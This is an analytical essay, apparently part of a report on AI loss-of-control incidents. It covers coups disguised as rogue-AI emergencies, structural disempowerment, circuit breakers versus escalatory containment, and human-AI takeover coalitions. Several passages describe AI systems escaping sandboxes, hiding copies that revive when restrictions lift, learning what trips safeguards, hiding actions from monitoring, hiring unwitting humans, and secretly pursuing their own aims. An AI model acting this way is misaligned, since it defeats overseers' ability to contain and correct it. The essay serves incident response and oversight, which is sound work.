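
This error might seem minor. If the plotters depend on AI, switching it off should stop them, even if everyone wrongly blames the AI.

Shutting down the AI can sometimes stop a human power grab. In one scenario from *AI-enabled coups*, the head of a government AI project orders combat robots to surround the White House, and military leaders can't countermand the order. If someone outside his control could turn off every robot, the coup would probably collapse that day, because he would again need soldiers and officials willing to obey him, and he may have few. The shutdown has to come early, while there are still human staff who can take over the AI's work and before he has filled the important offices with his own people.

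A shutdown also has to reach the plotters' own systems. Suppose the president's office runs 1,000 AI agents, and parliament, the courts and the press run another 1,000 between them. A complete shutdown leaves neither side with any. If the president's office is exempt, only the president still has agents, which is worse than no shutdown if the president is the one seizing power.

Some exemptions will be unavoidable, because hospitals and power grids may depend on AI by then. It matters who grants them and whether anyone independent can check them. A plotter could describe his own systems as essential to national defence, or even to hunting the rogue AI. He could also keep copies of them on private machines that the authorities don't know about.

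Even a complete shutdown can come too late. It won't remove a police chief already appointed or repeal a decree already issued. If an agency has replaced most of its staff with AI, the few people the plotter has kept may be the only ones left to do its work. His opponents might also lose more from the shutdown than he would if, by then, they depend more on AI, for example to organise protests or examine thousands of government orders.

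### Signs that people are behind a supposed rogue AI

An honest government facing a real rogue AI might do some of the following too, so responders should check the explanation before they accuse anyone.

- The shutdown exempts the people who ordered it. A defence ministry may genuinely need some systems, but it should be able to say which ones and let outsiders inspect them.
- Emergency powers have no end date, or they cover things that have nothing to do with AI. A ban on public meetings does little to stop software. Officials may have drafted the order in haste, in which case they should be willing to correct it.
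- The damage consistently helps one faction. A misaligned AI could harm the opposition's party headquarters by chance, but it is less likely to hit the electoral commission and two critical newspapers in the same week and spare the government.
- Only the leader's own staff have seen the evidence. Some secrecy is reasonable, but judges and opposition legislators with security clearance could examine the logs in private.
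- Officials want to delete or retrain the model before anyone has copied it and its training records. Engineers might want this for safety, but they could keep a copy on a machine with no network connection.
- The investigation stops at the model. No one has asked who removed its safeguards, who could alter its training, or who gave it access to the systems it attacked.
- The attacks stop as soon as the leader gets the powers he asked for. Those powers may have worked, so responders should check whether anyone had actually used them before the attacks stopped.

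## When structural loss of control is treated as a conspiracy

Responders who look for the people behind an AI crisis can mistake a structural loss of control for a conspiracy, even though the people who hand decisions to AI may never have met.

Suppose an inspector finds that a tax office lets AI settle most disputes without a human check. The director has had several lunches with the AI supplier, and some officials signed approvals without opening the files. The inspector suspects a plot to take over the country's tax records. Police arrest the director and two deputies, and the supplier loses its contract. The new director inherits the same backlog, the same minister asking why refunds are late, and even fewer staff who can assess a return by hand. Within six months she has hired another supplier and given its AI the same permissions, and the police have started investigating her too.

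### How institutions could stop needing people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. That dependence may protect people more than their votes do, since a government that treats its population badly enough runs short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. AI could end the dependence without taking away anyone's vote.

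About 60% of US national output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected to automate, which would make automation harder to avoid. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will lose ground first to teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people value, and this could begin long before AI works alone.

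States funded by oil are a partial precedent for states in which AI has replaced taxpayers, because a government can more easily ignore its citizens if it doesn't need their taxes. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, makes this comparison but wrongly claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, though they do have little say in who governs them. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. A state that already had good institutions might therefore stay responsive to its citizens after AI replaced them as taxpayers.

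Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, but one that AI systems wrote and spread could outlast the people it harmed. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the process, since people's values shape how they govern everything else. It says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014.

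Trouble in one system can spread to the others. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules. Attempts to fix the trouble can also backfire. A state that supports its unemployed citizens with taxes on AI gains power over them while needing them less. Nobody has to plan any of this. A minister who automates a benefits office and an investor who prefers firms with few employees can both act legally and for ordinary reasons.

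### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this process could disempower everyone. If AI did all the work, people would lose their wages, but the income would go to those who still owned capital. The essay also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let competition strip them of power, since well-aligned AI could warn them and help them negotiate. It guesses that a world where alignment is solved but everyone loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

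This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is less reassuring for the public, because the author accepts that markets and culture could disempower almost everyone except a small elite. This would still be a takeover, even if the elite never set out to seize power.

The essay also argues that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerged. They would have more time than in a coup, but their growing dependence on AI would make the problem harder to reverse.

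In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but not how people might organise against it, so society seems to decline with little resistance. Past technologies met strikes, political movements and sudden changes of opinion, and Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. He is probably right that the decline wouldn't be smooth. But resistance only helps if it changes the conditions that cause the problem, and an angry public might prefer arrests to those changes.

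### Why replacing the people in charge changes little

Suppose ten equal firms make all the decisions in an industry, and each delegates 60% of its decisions to AI. Investigators conclude that three of them are behind the trend, and a court forbids those three to use AI. They make 30% of the industry's decisions, so the share made by AI falls from 60% to 42%.

The three firms are now slower and more expensive, and their customers start to leave. Once half have moved to the other seven firms, AI makes 51% of the industry's decisions. Once all of them have moved, the share is back to 60%, though the court's order is still in force and all three firms have obeyed it.

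A rule that limited all ten firms to 42% would produce the same initial drop, and customers couldn't undo it by switching among them. The rule could still fail if an eleventh firm opened abroad, or if the ten paid clerks to approve whatever the AI decided. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it.

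*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows mathematically why a new manager would tend to make the same choice as the old one. In its model, a firm saves money when it replaces a worker with AI, but the worker then has less to spend, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. In the paper's example, AI does a $100 task for $30, so the firm saves $70 and the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss. It therefore gains from automating any task that costs less than $66.50 to switch over, although the ten firms together would earn the most if they automated only tasks that cost less than $35 to switch over.

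This calculation doesn't depend on who the manager is. Even closing three of the firms permanently would make little difference, since each of the remaining seven would bear $5 of the loss and stop at $65. A voluntary pact would also fail, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In this example, the tax would be $31.50 per task, the part of the loss that falls on the other nine firms.

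The model is about lost sales, not lost control, and assumes identical firms. But a successor who faces the same costs and rivals has the same reasons to delegate.

Italy tried removing culprits on a large scale. In February 1992, prosecutors in Milan arrested Mario Chiesa, a Socialist politician who ran a retirement home, for taking a bribe. The investigation spread to thousands of politicians and businesspeople, and within about two years the parties that had governed Italy for decades had collapsed. The corruption researchers Donatella della Porta and Alberto Vannucci found that corruption survived, with different people organising it. Bribery is deliberate, so the parallel with delegation isn't exact, but the new officials awarded similar contracts under similarly weak controls.

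### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, more than half of that within minutes, and then recovered most of the sudden drop in about half an hour. People soon began looking for a culprit. On 15 May, Reuters named Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager that had sold 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The firm replied that this was about 1% of the day's trading and that it believed it was one of 250 firms in that market during the sell-off, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The exchange defended the sale as a legitimate way for a large investor to reduce its risk.

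Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. Their staffs published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It described a market already nervous about European government debt. Waddell & Reed's program sold at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

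In about 15 seconds these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

An automatic safeguard then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The CFTC explained that such a pause lets new orders arrive and restore balance. Prices began to recover soon afterwards. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

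Five years later, prosecutors produced one. In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, pushes prices down by making it look as if many people want to sell. The program ran for over two hours on the day of the crash. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

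Whether he helped cause the crash is much less certain. The US authorities argued that his orders had contributed to the shortage of buyers. But he had switched his program off at about 2.40 pm, a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, who analysed detailed trading data, concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions combined with a large, badly executed sale. Sarao may have weakened the market somewhat, and he certainly broke the law, but his guilty plea doesn't show that the crash would have been avoided without him.

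The regulators had begun changing the trading rules before anyone was charged. In June 2010, a month after the crash, they introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced it with limits that stop trades too far from a share's recent price, and pause trading if the price stays at the limit. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the official finding that the existing market-wide halts, the first of which required a 10% fall in the Dow, had not come into effect on 6 May. The regulators also lowered that first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which fell by more than 8% that day.

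These halts work whether the seller is a pension fund, a criminal or a faulty program. In March 2020 the exchanges stopped trading across the whole market four times as investors panicked about the pandemic, and nobody had to identify a manipulator first. Sarao's arrest did not put an end to sudden falls in the market. Four months later, on 24 August 2015, prices swung so violently that exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Some of the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth, and the exchanges later revised the rules.

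### Why people look for plotters

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, first published in 1945, the philosopher Karl Popper criticised what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the belief that to explain a war, a shortage or a slump, one must find the people who wanted and planned it. Popper accepted that conspiracies happen, but he thought they seldom go as planned, because other people react in ways the conspirators didn't expect. Many important events are side effects. For example, someone who urgently wants to buy a house doesn't want prices to rise, but helps to raise them by joining the market.

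Popper also warned about people who believe in conspiracies and come to power. They may fight conspirators who don't exist, and when their policies fail, they blame more conspirators. The tax office's police come close to this when they open a file on the second director.

The philosopher Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that hardly anyone holds the view Popper attacked, which is that plots explain everything. He also pointed out that many plots have succeeded. Pigden is right that Popper's argument can't rule out a conspiracy in any particular case. The argument shows only that a harmful result is not, by itself, evidence of a plan.

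Experiments suggest that people readily infer intentions. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. When asked what had happened, all but one student described the shapes as if they were alive, often as characters in a story. In 2008, Evelyn Rosset asked adults to judge whether actions such as setting a house on fire were intentional or accidental. Participants who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and correct themselves if they have time. However, a 2012 paper by Jamie Hughes, Joshua Sandry and David Trafimow reported evidence against such a general bias.

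An experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, published in 2003, is closer to the decisions that institutions make about AI. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme. In one version, the chairman hears that the programme will harm the environment and answers that he doesn't care and just wants to make as much profit as he can. In the other, the programme will help the environment, and he gives the same answer. Of those who read the first version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

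Knobe thinks moral judgments are part of how people decide what counts as intentional, so he doesn't treat this as a simple mistake. But it matters to responders whether someone planned a harm or only accepted it. A hospital director who knows that automation will leave doctors with less say, and doesn't care, may deserve blame. But he isn't carrying out a plan to disempower doctors, and even if responders stop him, the next director will have the same savings to gain from automating.

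### When the beneficiaries do conspire

A trend that nobody planned can still make some people rich and powerful, which gives them a strong reason to protect it. They can lobby against limits, agree among themselves not to compete on safety, or hide evidence of harm. If responders accept "the system did it" as a full explanation, these people will readily use it to avoid blame.

Someone who blames a problem entirely on market forces can miss a real conspiracy, as the case of the tobacco industry shows. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. But market forces were also at work, because ordinary demand sustained cigarette sales and a new chief executive at any of the companies would have faced the same pressure to sell.

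AI could make such cases harder to judge. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without anyone telling them to, so identical prices would not prove that executives had met in secret. But if executives discovered the collusion and kept the software because it raised profits, a court could reasonably examine that choice.

Legal action against the tobacco companies also contributed to reform. In 1998 they settled with 46 American states, agreeing to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and release internal documents. The states then passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to set money aside too, so that they couldn't undercut the others. These laws addressed the problem of the ten firms by making almost the whole industry bear similar costs.

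An AI case could help in the same way if it forced a supplier to disclose how often officials overruled its system, or removed someone who was bribing legislators to block a rule. Reform can also help prosecutors. Congress explicitly banned spoofing in July 2010, two months after the Flash Crash, and prosecutors later used that ban for one of their charges against Sarao.

Prosecution replaces reform when officials postpone new rules until the trial is over, or settle the case for a fine and keep the evidence secret. A trial also attracts attention that slower problems don't. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep rushing to visible emergencies while people's economic influence declines unnoticed. The scenario is speculative and set around 2049, but a minister who can announce an arrest today already has less reason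 to start a reform that may take years. Before announcing the arrest, the minister should ask what would prevent the suspect's successor from doing the same thing legally.

### Signs that there is no conspiracy

The clearest sign that a loss of control is structural is that the trend resumes each time a suspected conspirator is removed. That can also happen when accomplices remain, so investigators should check whether the successor had any contact with the person they removed. If a successor from another city who never knew that person restores the same AI permissions within months, the office's workload is a better explanation than a hidden network.

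Investigators should also doubt that there is a conspiracy if the list of suspects keeps growing, especially if the suspects are rivals who lose money when the others succeed. A conspiracy can be large, but its members need some way to coordinate. Ten hospital trusts that have never exchanged a message probably reached the same decision separately.

Openness is another clue that a loss of control is structural, because people who are plotting rarely announce it. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Openness doesn't rule out a conspiracy, though, since a powerful group might present its plan as inevitable.

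When many institutions change at once, they may look coordinated even if they aren't. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the economics of firms that combine people and AI. In the model, an industry can suddenly replace its human-only firms once production by AI becomes cheaper. Investigators who see fifty companies dismiss their claims staff in one month should therefore check whether the price of the software fell just before. They should also look at the companies that kept their staff. If those companies lost customers, competition could explain the dismissals. If they received threats, or lost their licences after refusing to join in, investigators should resume looking for the people responsible.

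## When a deliberate takeover is taken for a system failure, or the reverse

Responders can misattribute a takeover before they name any culprit, by misjudging whether a person or AI system is working against them. Engineers usually deal with a failure by stopping the system, repairing it and restarting it. That suits a faulty program, but an opponent may wait for the restart and then continue the takeover.

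### Circuit breakers and escalatory measures

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a response plan on this distinction. It divides incidents people could still recover from into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because they have come to depend on AI or because AI systems interact faster than anyone can follow.

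He recommends circuit breakers for accidental incidents. A circuit breaker is a prepared, often automatic interruption that operators can reset soon afterwards, like the halt in share trading when prices fall too fast. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants have similar emergency shutdown systems. People who rely on a breaker assume that the problem comes from events moving too fast or systems being too tightly linked, so breaking the link will end it.

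Adversarial incidents call for escalatory measures, because an opponent adapts to whatever responders do. Someone in authority orders each step deliberately and keeps it in force until responders verify that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher sorts both kinds of measure into three classes of severity.

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidental incidents | Escalatory measures for adversarial incidents |
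|---|---|---|
| 0: local steps, up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast AI can act, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, sending other AI against it |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
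| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

The harm from an incident should be roughly as large as the harm the measure would do. He therefore thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable in Class 2, where a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

One of his accidental categories, "emergent autonomous dynamics", is especially easy to misjudge. In this case, AI systems embedded in several kinds of infrastructure begin to coordinate or reinforce one another, although none of them has a hostile aim. He prescribes a circuit breaker, but people in a control room would see only something that looked like a hostile attack.

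Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his scope, though he acknowledges that telling the two types apart is very important. He also says a response should still work when detection and verification work poorly. This is hard to accept because responders need a diagnosis to choose between the columns of his table and verification to know when to stop escalating.

### When a circuit breaker gives a hostile system its access back

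Suppose a circuit breaker disconnects the logistics company's agents after a burst of strange traffic. Engineers find an overloaded server, restart it and restore the agents' access four hours later. If the agents were copying themselves to rented machines, they can now continue. They also have a record of how much traffic trips the breaker, how long the staff take to respond and which copies nobody found.

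Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started. In his example, a hostile system hides copies of itself on people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs in the news that officials are relaxing the restrictions, it revives the system. The system would also have learned from its failed attempt, leaving responders worse off than at the start.

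OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in July 2026, when agents regained internet access the day after it resumed its evaluations. The agents may simply have tried again, since no one has shown that they learned anything from the interruption.

Restarting a system before finding the fault can let the failure recur, even when the cause is only a worn part. On 22 February 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically, so the operators shut it down by hand. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, they restarted the reactor without realising that the automatic system had failed. The automatic system failed again on 25 February.

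Staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when they looked more closely at a computer printout of the events of 22 February, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983). The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes both failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. So staff had the evidence they needed before they restarted the reactor, but nobody had examined it carefully enough.

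### When responders escalate against a malfunction

Suppose AI systems that trade electricity and AI systems that balance the grid start reacting to one another, and the supply swings wildly in three states at once. Officials mistake this for an attack by a hostile AI. They disconnect networks, then data centres, then parts of the grid, causing all the harm that large shutdowns do. Disconnecting only the trading systems from the grid for an hour would have ended the swings.

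A badly timed stop can also create new faults. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an interruption that falls between the destructive and constructive phases of an operation and leaves the system corrupted. For instance, a payments system might have taken money out of thousands of accounts but not yet paid it to anyone. Officials who saw the missing money could mistake it for further proof of an attack and escalate again.

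Officials would also have trouble knowing when to stop. Escalation ends when they have verified that the threat is gone, but here there is nothing to find or delete. Finding nothing would not reassure them much if, as Gruetzemacher expects, a contained rogue AI would stay hidden. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the system is hostile and a 90% chance that a hostile system would stay quiet for a month. If a harmless system would always be quiet, a quiet month lowers the chance of hostility only to about 18%. Officials could keep the networks off for a long time on that basis.

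Once people learn that the alarm was false, they may be less willing to give or obey the next order, even if it is justified. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this danger to the lack of a workable definition of loss of control, which could encourage officials to raise false alarms. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* adds that no clear thresholds define when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

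For now, American officials would struggle to escalate quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. In two recent events, on-site generators and batteries also kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. These obstacles make a hasty blackout less likely, but they would hinder the response just as much if the system really were hostile.

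### When people dismiss a plot as a malfunction

In January 2000, Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia, turned down a job application from Vitek Boden, an engineer who had supervised the installation of its new sewage control system. Later that month, pumps stopped working, alarms failed and pumping stations lost contact with the central computer. The council suspected faults in the new system and had the installers reinstall it, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Reinstalling it didn't help, because Boden was driving around the area with his former employer's equipment and sending commands to the pumps by radio.

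In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss report that the engineer in charge later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. The system kept no logs, so the installers had to add a program that recorded radio traffic. On 16 March, after nearly two months of faults, they confirmed that a person was responsible. They didn't yet know who, and ten days later about 800,000 litres of sewage overflowed. Police caught Boden on 23 April. At his trial he argued that malfunctions or staff errors could have caused some of the messages, but the court convicted him.

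Boden wanted revenge on a council and a former employer, and he acted alone. A group attempting a takeover could have far more influence over the investigation. Suppose AI systems at several ministries start routing decisions around the officials who would object to them. An auditor concludes that managers have been careless, and the government commissions a six-month review and plans new training. This would be a sensible response to a structural loss of control. But if a faction had arranged the changes, its members would have six months to fill more posts and might sit on the review.

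Gruetzemacher's framework wouldn't correct this error, because it uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, which excludes obedient systems. A circuit breaker that paused the faction's AI for a day would leave the faction in office.

This mistake is particularly dangerous because a takeover can be faster than reform. A trading halt can last seconds, and a developer can investigate and repair its systems in a couple of weeks. At Maroochy, it took about seven weeks to recognise an attack and another 38 days to catch the attacker. Reforms usually take a year or more. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and by 14 July, less than six months later, his government had made the Nazis the only legal party. Nobody mistook that for a malfunction, but a group that moved half as fast could still finish before most reforms took effect.

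### A breaker that waits for an explanation

A single event can call for both circuit breakers and escalatory measures, and Gruetzemacher accepts that his categories overlap. In the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately coordinated through a message board. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that testing agents one at a time can miss what they accomplish together. A circuit breaker on communication between agents might have stopped the coordination. But the agents also kept finding ways around controls, so OpenAI would have needed to leave the restrictions in place until it understood how.

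Cutting the connection was right whether the cause was a deliberate takeover or a system failure. The diagnosis matters most when someone wants to restore the connection, so responders could use a breaker that trips automatically but stays off until someone has checked the cause.

Nuclear plants already work roughly this way. Gruetzemacher cites emergency reactor shutdowns as an example of circuit breakers designed for a quick reset, but after the Salem failures the NRC told operators, in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), to have procedures ensuring that the causes of an unplanned shutdown are "fully understood prior to plant restart". Gruetzemacher goes part of the way, suggesting that systems restart in a limited "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone, and that a compromised breaker should leave them disconnected.

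OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it paused training after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming. They would have remained if it had corrected only the original configuration error.

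OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough to resume frontier AI training. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had separately found several vulnerabilities in its systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

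Delaying a restart can be expensive. On 28 March, 31 days after the second failure at Salem, NRC staff were still listing problems to resolve before a restart. Suppose that keeping an AI-run payments system off for ten days costs $20 million a day, or $200 million. If there is a 2% chance that the system is hostile, and a check would catch it half the time, the delay has a 1% chance of preventing a bad restart. The delay is therefore worth its cost only if a bad restart would cost more than $20 billion. A takeover could do that much damage, but few payment faults could. If a safe mode kept most payments flowing and cut the cost of waiting by 90%, the threshold would fall to $2 billion.

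A breaker that stays off also gives power to whoever can trip it or delay the investigation. A minister planning a coup could use one to keep parliament's AI systems offline for weeks by insisting that the experts needed more time.

### How the signs change over time

A single snapshot often won't show whether a system has failed or is under attack. For small power sources connected to the grid, *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that physical measurements alone don't separate the two accurately, so it combines them with system logs. It tests the method on only five case studies, one of which involves a false classification. Responders can learn more than a snapshot shows by changing something and watching what happens.

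When fake messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, the investigator at Maroochy renumbered the real station as 3, so any further message from "14" had to be false. After he blocked those messages, the intruder switched to number 1 and, in April, to number 4. One night another engineer noticed that someone was reversing his changes as he made them, which went on for about half an hour, according to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*.

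| What to watch | Malfunction | Deliberate action | How a patient adversary could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a block | The fault stops, or returns in the same form | The activity finds another route | Accept the block and wait |
| Repairs | They last until something else breaks | Someone reverses them | Leave them alone until the engineers have gone |
| Timing | Faults follow heavy use, bad weather or software updates | Activity follows staff absences or steps in the investigation | Act only when the system is busy |
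| Number of faults | It stays near its usual level or rises with use | It jumps without a technical reason | Stay within the usual range |
| A decoy, such as a retired station number | Nothing uses it | An intruder uses it | Avoid anything that engineers have recently changed |

Adaptation is weaker evidence against an AI agent than it was against Boden. An agent trying to finish a harmless task may also look for another route when someone blocks it, so adaptation shows that the agent is pursuing a goal but not that it wants to take control. Responders may not need to know whether it wants control before they contain it. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that control has failed once people can't stop an AI system's consequential unauthorised actions in time, whatever the system intended.

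Responders' own repairs can also make it harder to tell a takeover from a system failure. Some of the strange messages Boden pointed to at his trial came from maintenance staff trying to undo the damage.

Patience also has drawbacks for an adversary. Before the attacks, the Maroochy system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day. If Boden had stayed within that range, he might have avoided suspicion for much longer, but he could have done much less damage each day. A hostile AI that waits for months also risks losing its access when engineers replace the model or happen to fix a flaw it relies on. A faction already in office can wait much longer, because each quiet month gives it time to make more appointments.

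## When people and AI systems are taking over together

Responders can identify a real culprit, take the right action against it and still fail because it had a partner. In a human–AI coalition, people and AI systems each contribute something the takeover needs, and some may not know they are cooperating. People usually supply legal authority and physical access. For example, a minister can sign a decree, and a technician can carry a hard drive out of a locked building. AI supplies speed and technical skill, perhaps by drafting 400 dismissal letters overnight or finding a flaw in the army's communications. Either side can supply money, since a person can pay for servers and an AI agent can steal from online accounts.

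No one has documented people and AI systems attempting a takeover together. The evidence comes from a website where AI agents hire people, from users who have preserved AI characters, and from research on armed groups that lost their leaders.

### Four kinds of coalition

The simplest coalition consists of people directing an obedient AI, as the defence minister does with his drones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if an AI were powerful enough to dominate humanity, making it obedient would only replace one danger with another. An obedient AI has no plans of its own, so arresting everyone who can give it orders may end the takeover, though the AI could keep carrying out the orders it already has.

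An AI system can also use people who don't know what they are helping with. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people online gains physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents do this. Its jobs have included taking a photograph, attending a meeting in person and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) points out that attackers normally have to find accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums, whereas an agent can hire someone on RentAHuman automatically. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, but registrations are a poor guide to actual hiring. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing.

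In a knowing alliance, people understand that the AI has aims of its own and help it anyway, for money, for a share of the power or out of sympathy. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes ChatGPT users who, from about April 2025, became attached to a persona, a character that the model played in their conversations. Some saved files known as "spores" so that the persona could reappear later, and many users shared guides for making them. A spore preserves only the character, not the abilities of the model that played it. Users also fairly often moved a persona to another model, and the idea often seemed to come from the AI. The essay is an informal survey of Reddit accounts, so it can't show how common this is.

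People may also believe they control an AI that is really pursuing its own aims. Suppose the minister asks his AI to recommend loyal officers for promotion, and it recommends officers who approve whatever it requests. To an investigator, this would look like a minister directing an obedient AI. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* who warned that plotters would have to trust their AI also thought that a human attempt would reduce the chance of avoiding any takeover more than it would reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The AI might even be secretly loyal to someone else, such as an executive at its developer, who would then be more important to the plot than the minister.

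| Coalition | What remains after arrests alone | What remains after a shutdown alone |
|---|---|---|
| People directing an obedient AI | An AI that still has its old orders, and anyone else who can give it new ones | People who are still in their posts and can restore a copy or switch to another model |
| AI using people who don't know it | An AI that can hire other people | Hired helpers, who will probably stop when the instructions and payments stop |
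| Knowing alliance | An AI that can look for new allies | Allies who want to restore it and may have a copy |
| People who wrongly believe they control the AI | An AI with its own aims and all the access they gave it | People who still want power and may install a different AI |

### How quickly each side can replace the other

Suppose, using invented figures, that a minister's aides can restore a deleted AI model in 2 days, and that the AI, if it survives, can recruit a replacement for an arrested ally in 5 days. If responders remove the people and the AI together, outsiders would need 60 days to build a new coalition. Responders need 10 days after they first act to find the backups, change the passwords and check whom the minister appointed.

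Shutting down only the AI systems gives responders 2 days, and arresting only the people gives them 5, so in either case the coalition is working again before the responders have finished. Doing both gives them 60 days, which is plenty of time to finish.

Repeating a partial remedy doesn't help enough either. If responders take 4 days to notice each recovery and act again, repeated shutdowns stop the coalition for only 2 days in every 6, and repeated arrests stop it for 5 days in every 9.

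Removing one side is enough if the other side can't replace it before responders finish. Changing the figures changes the answer:

| Situation | Time to replace the AI | Time to replace the people | Time for outsiders to start again | What is enough if responders need 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 2 days | 5 days | 60 days | Removing both together |
| Responders have seized every backup, and no other model is good enough | 30 days | 5 days | 60 days | A shutdown |
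| The plot needs a minister's signature | 2 days | 40 days | 60 days | Arrests |
| The plot needs only a public model and a few couriers | 1 hour | 1 day | 3 days | Nothing in this table |

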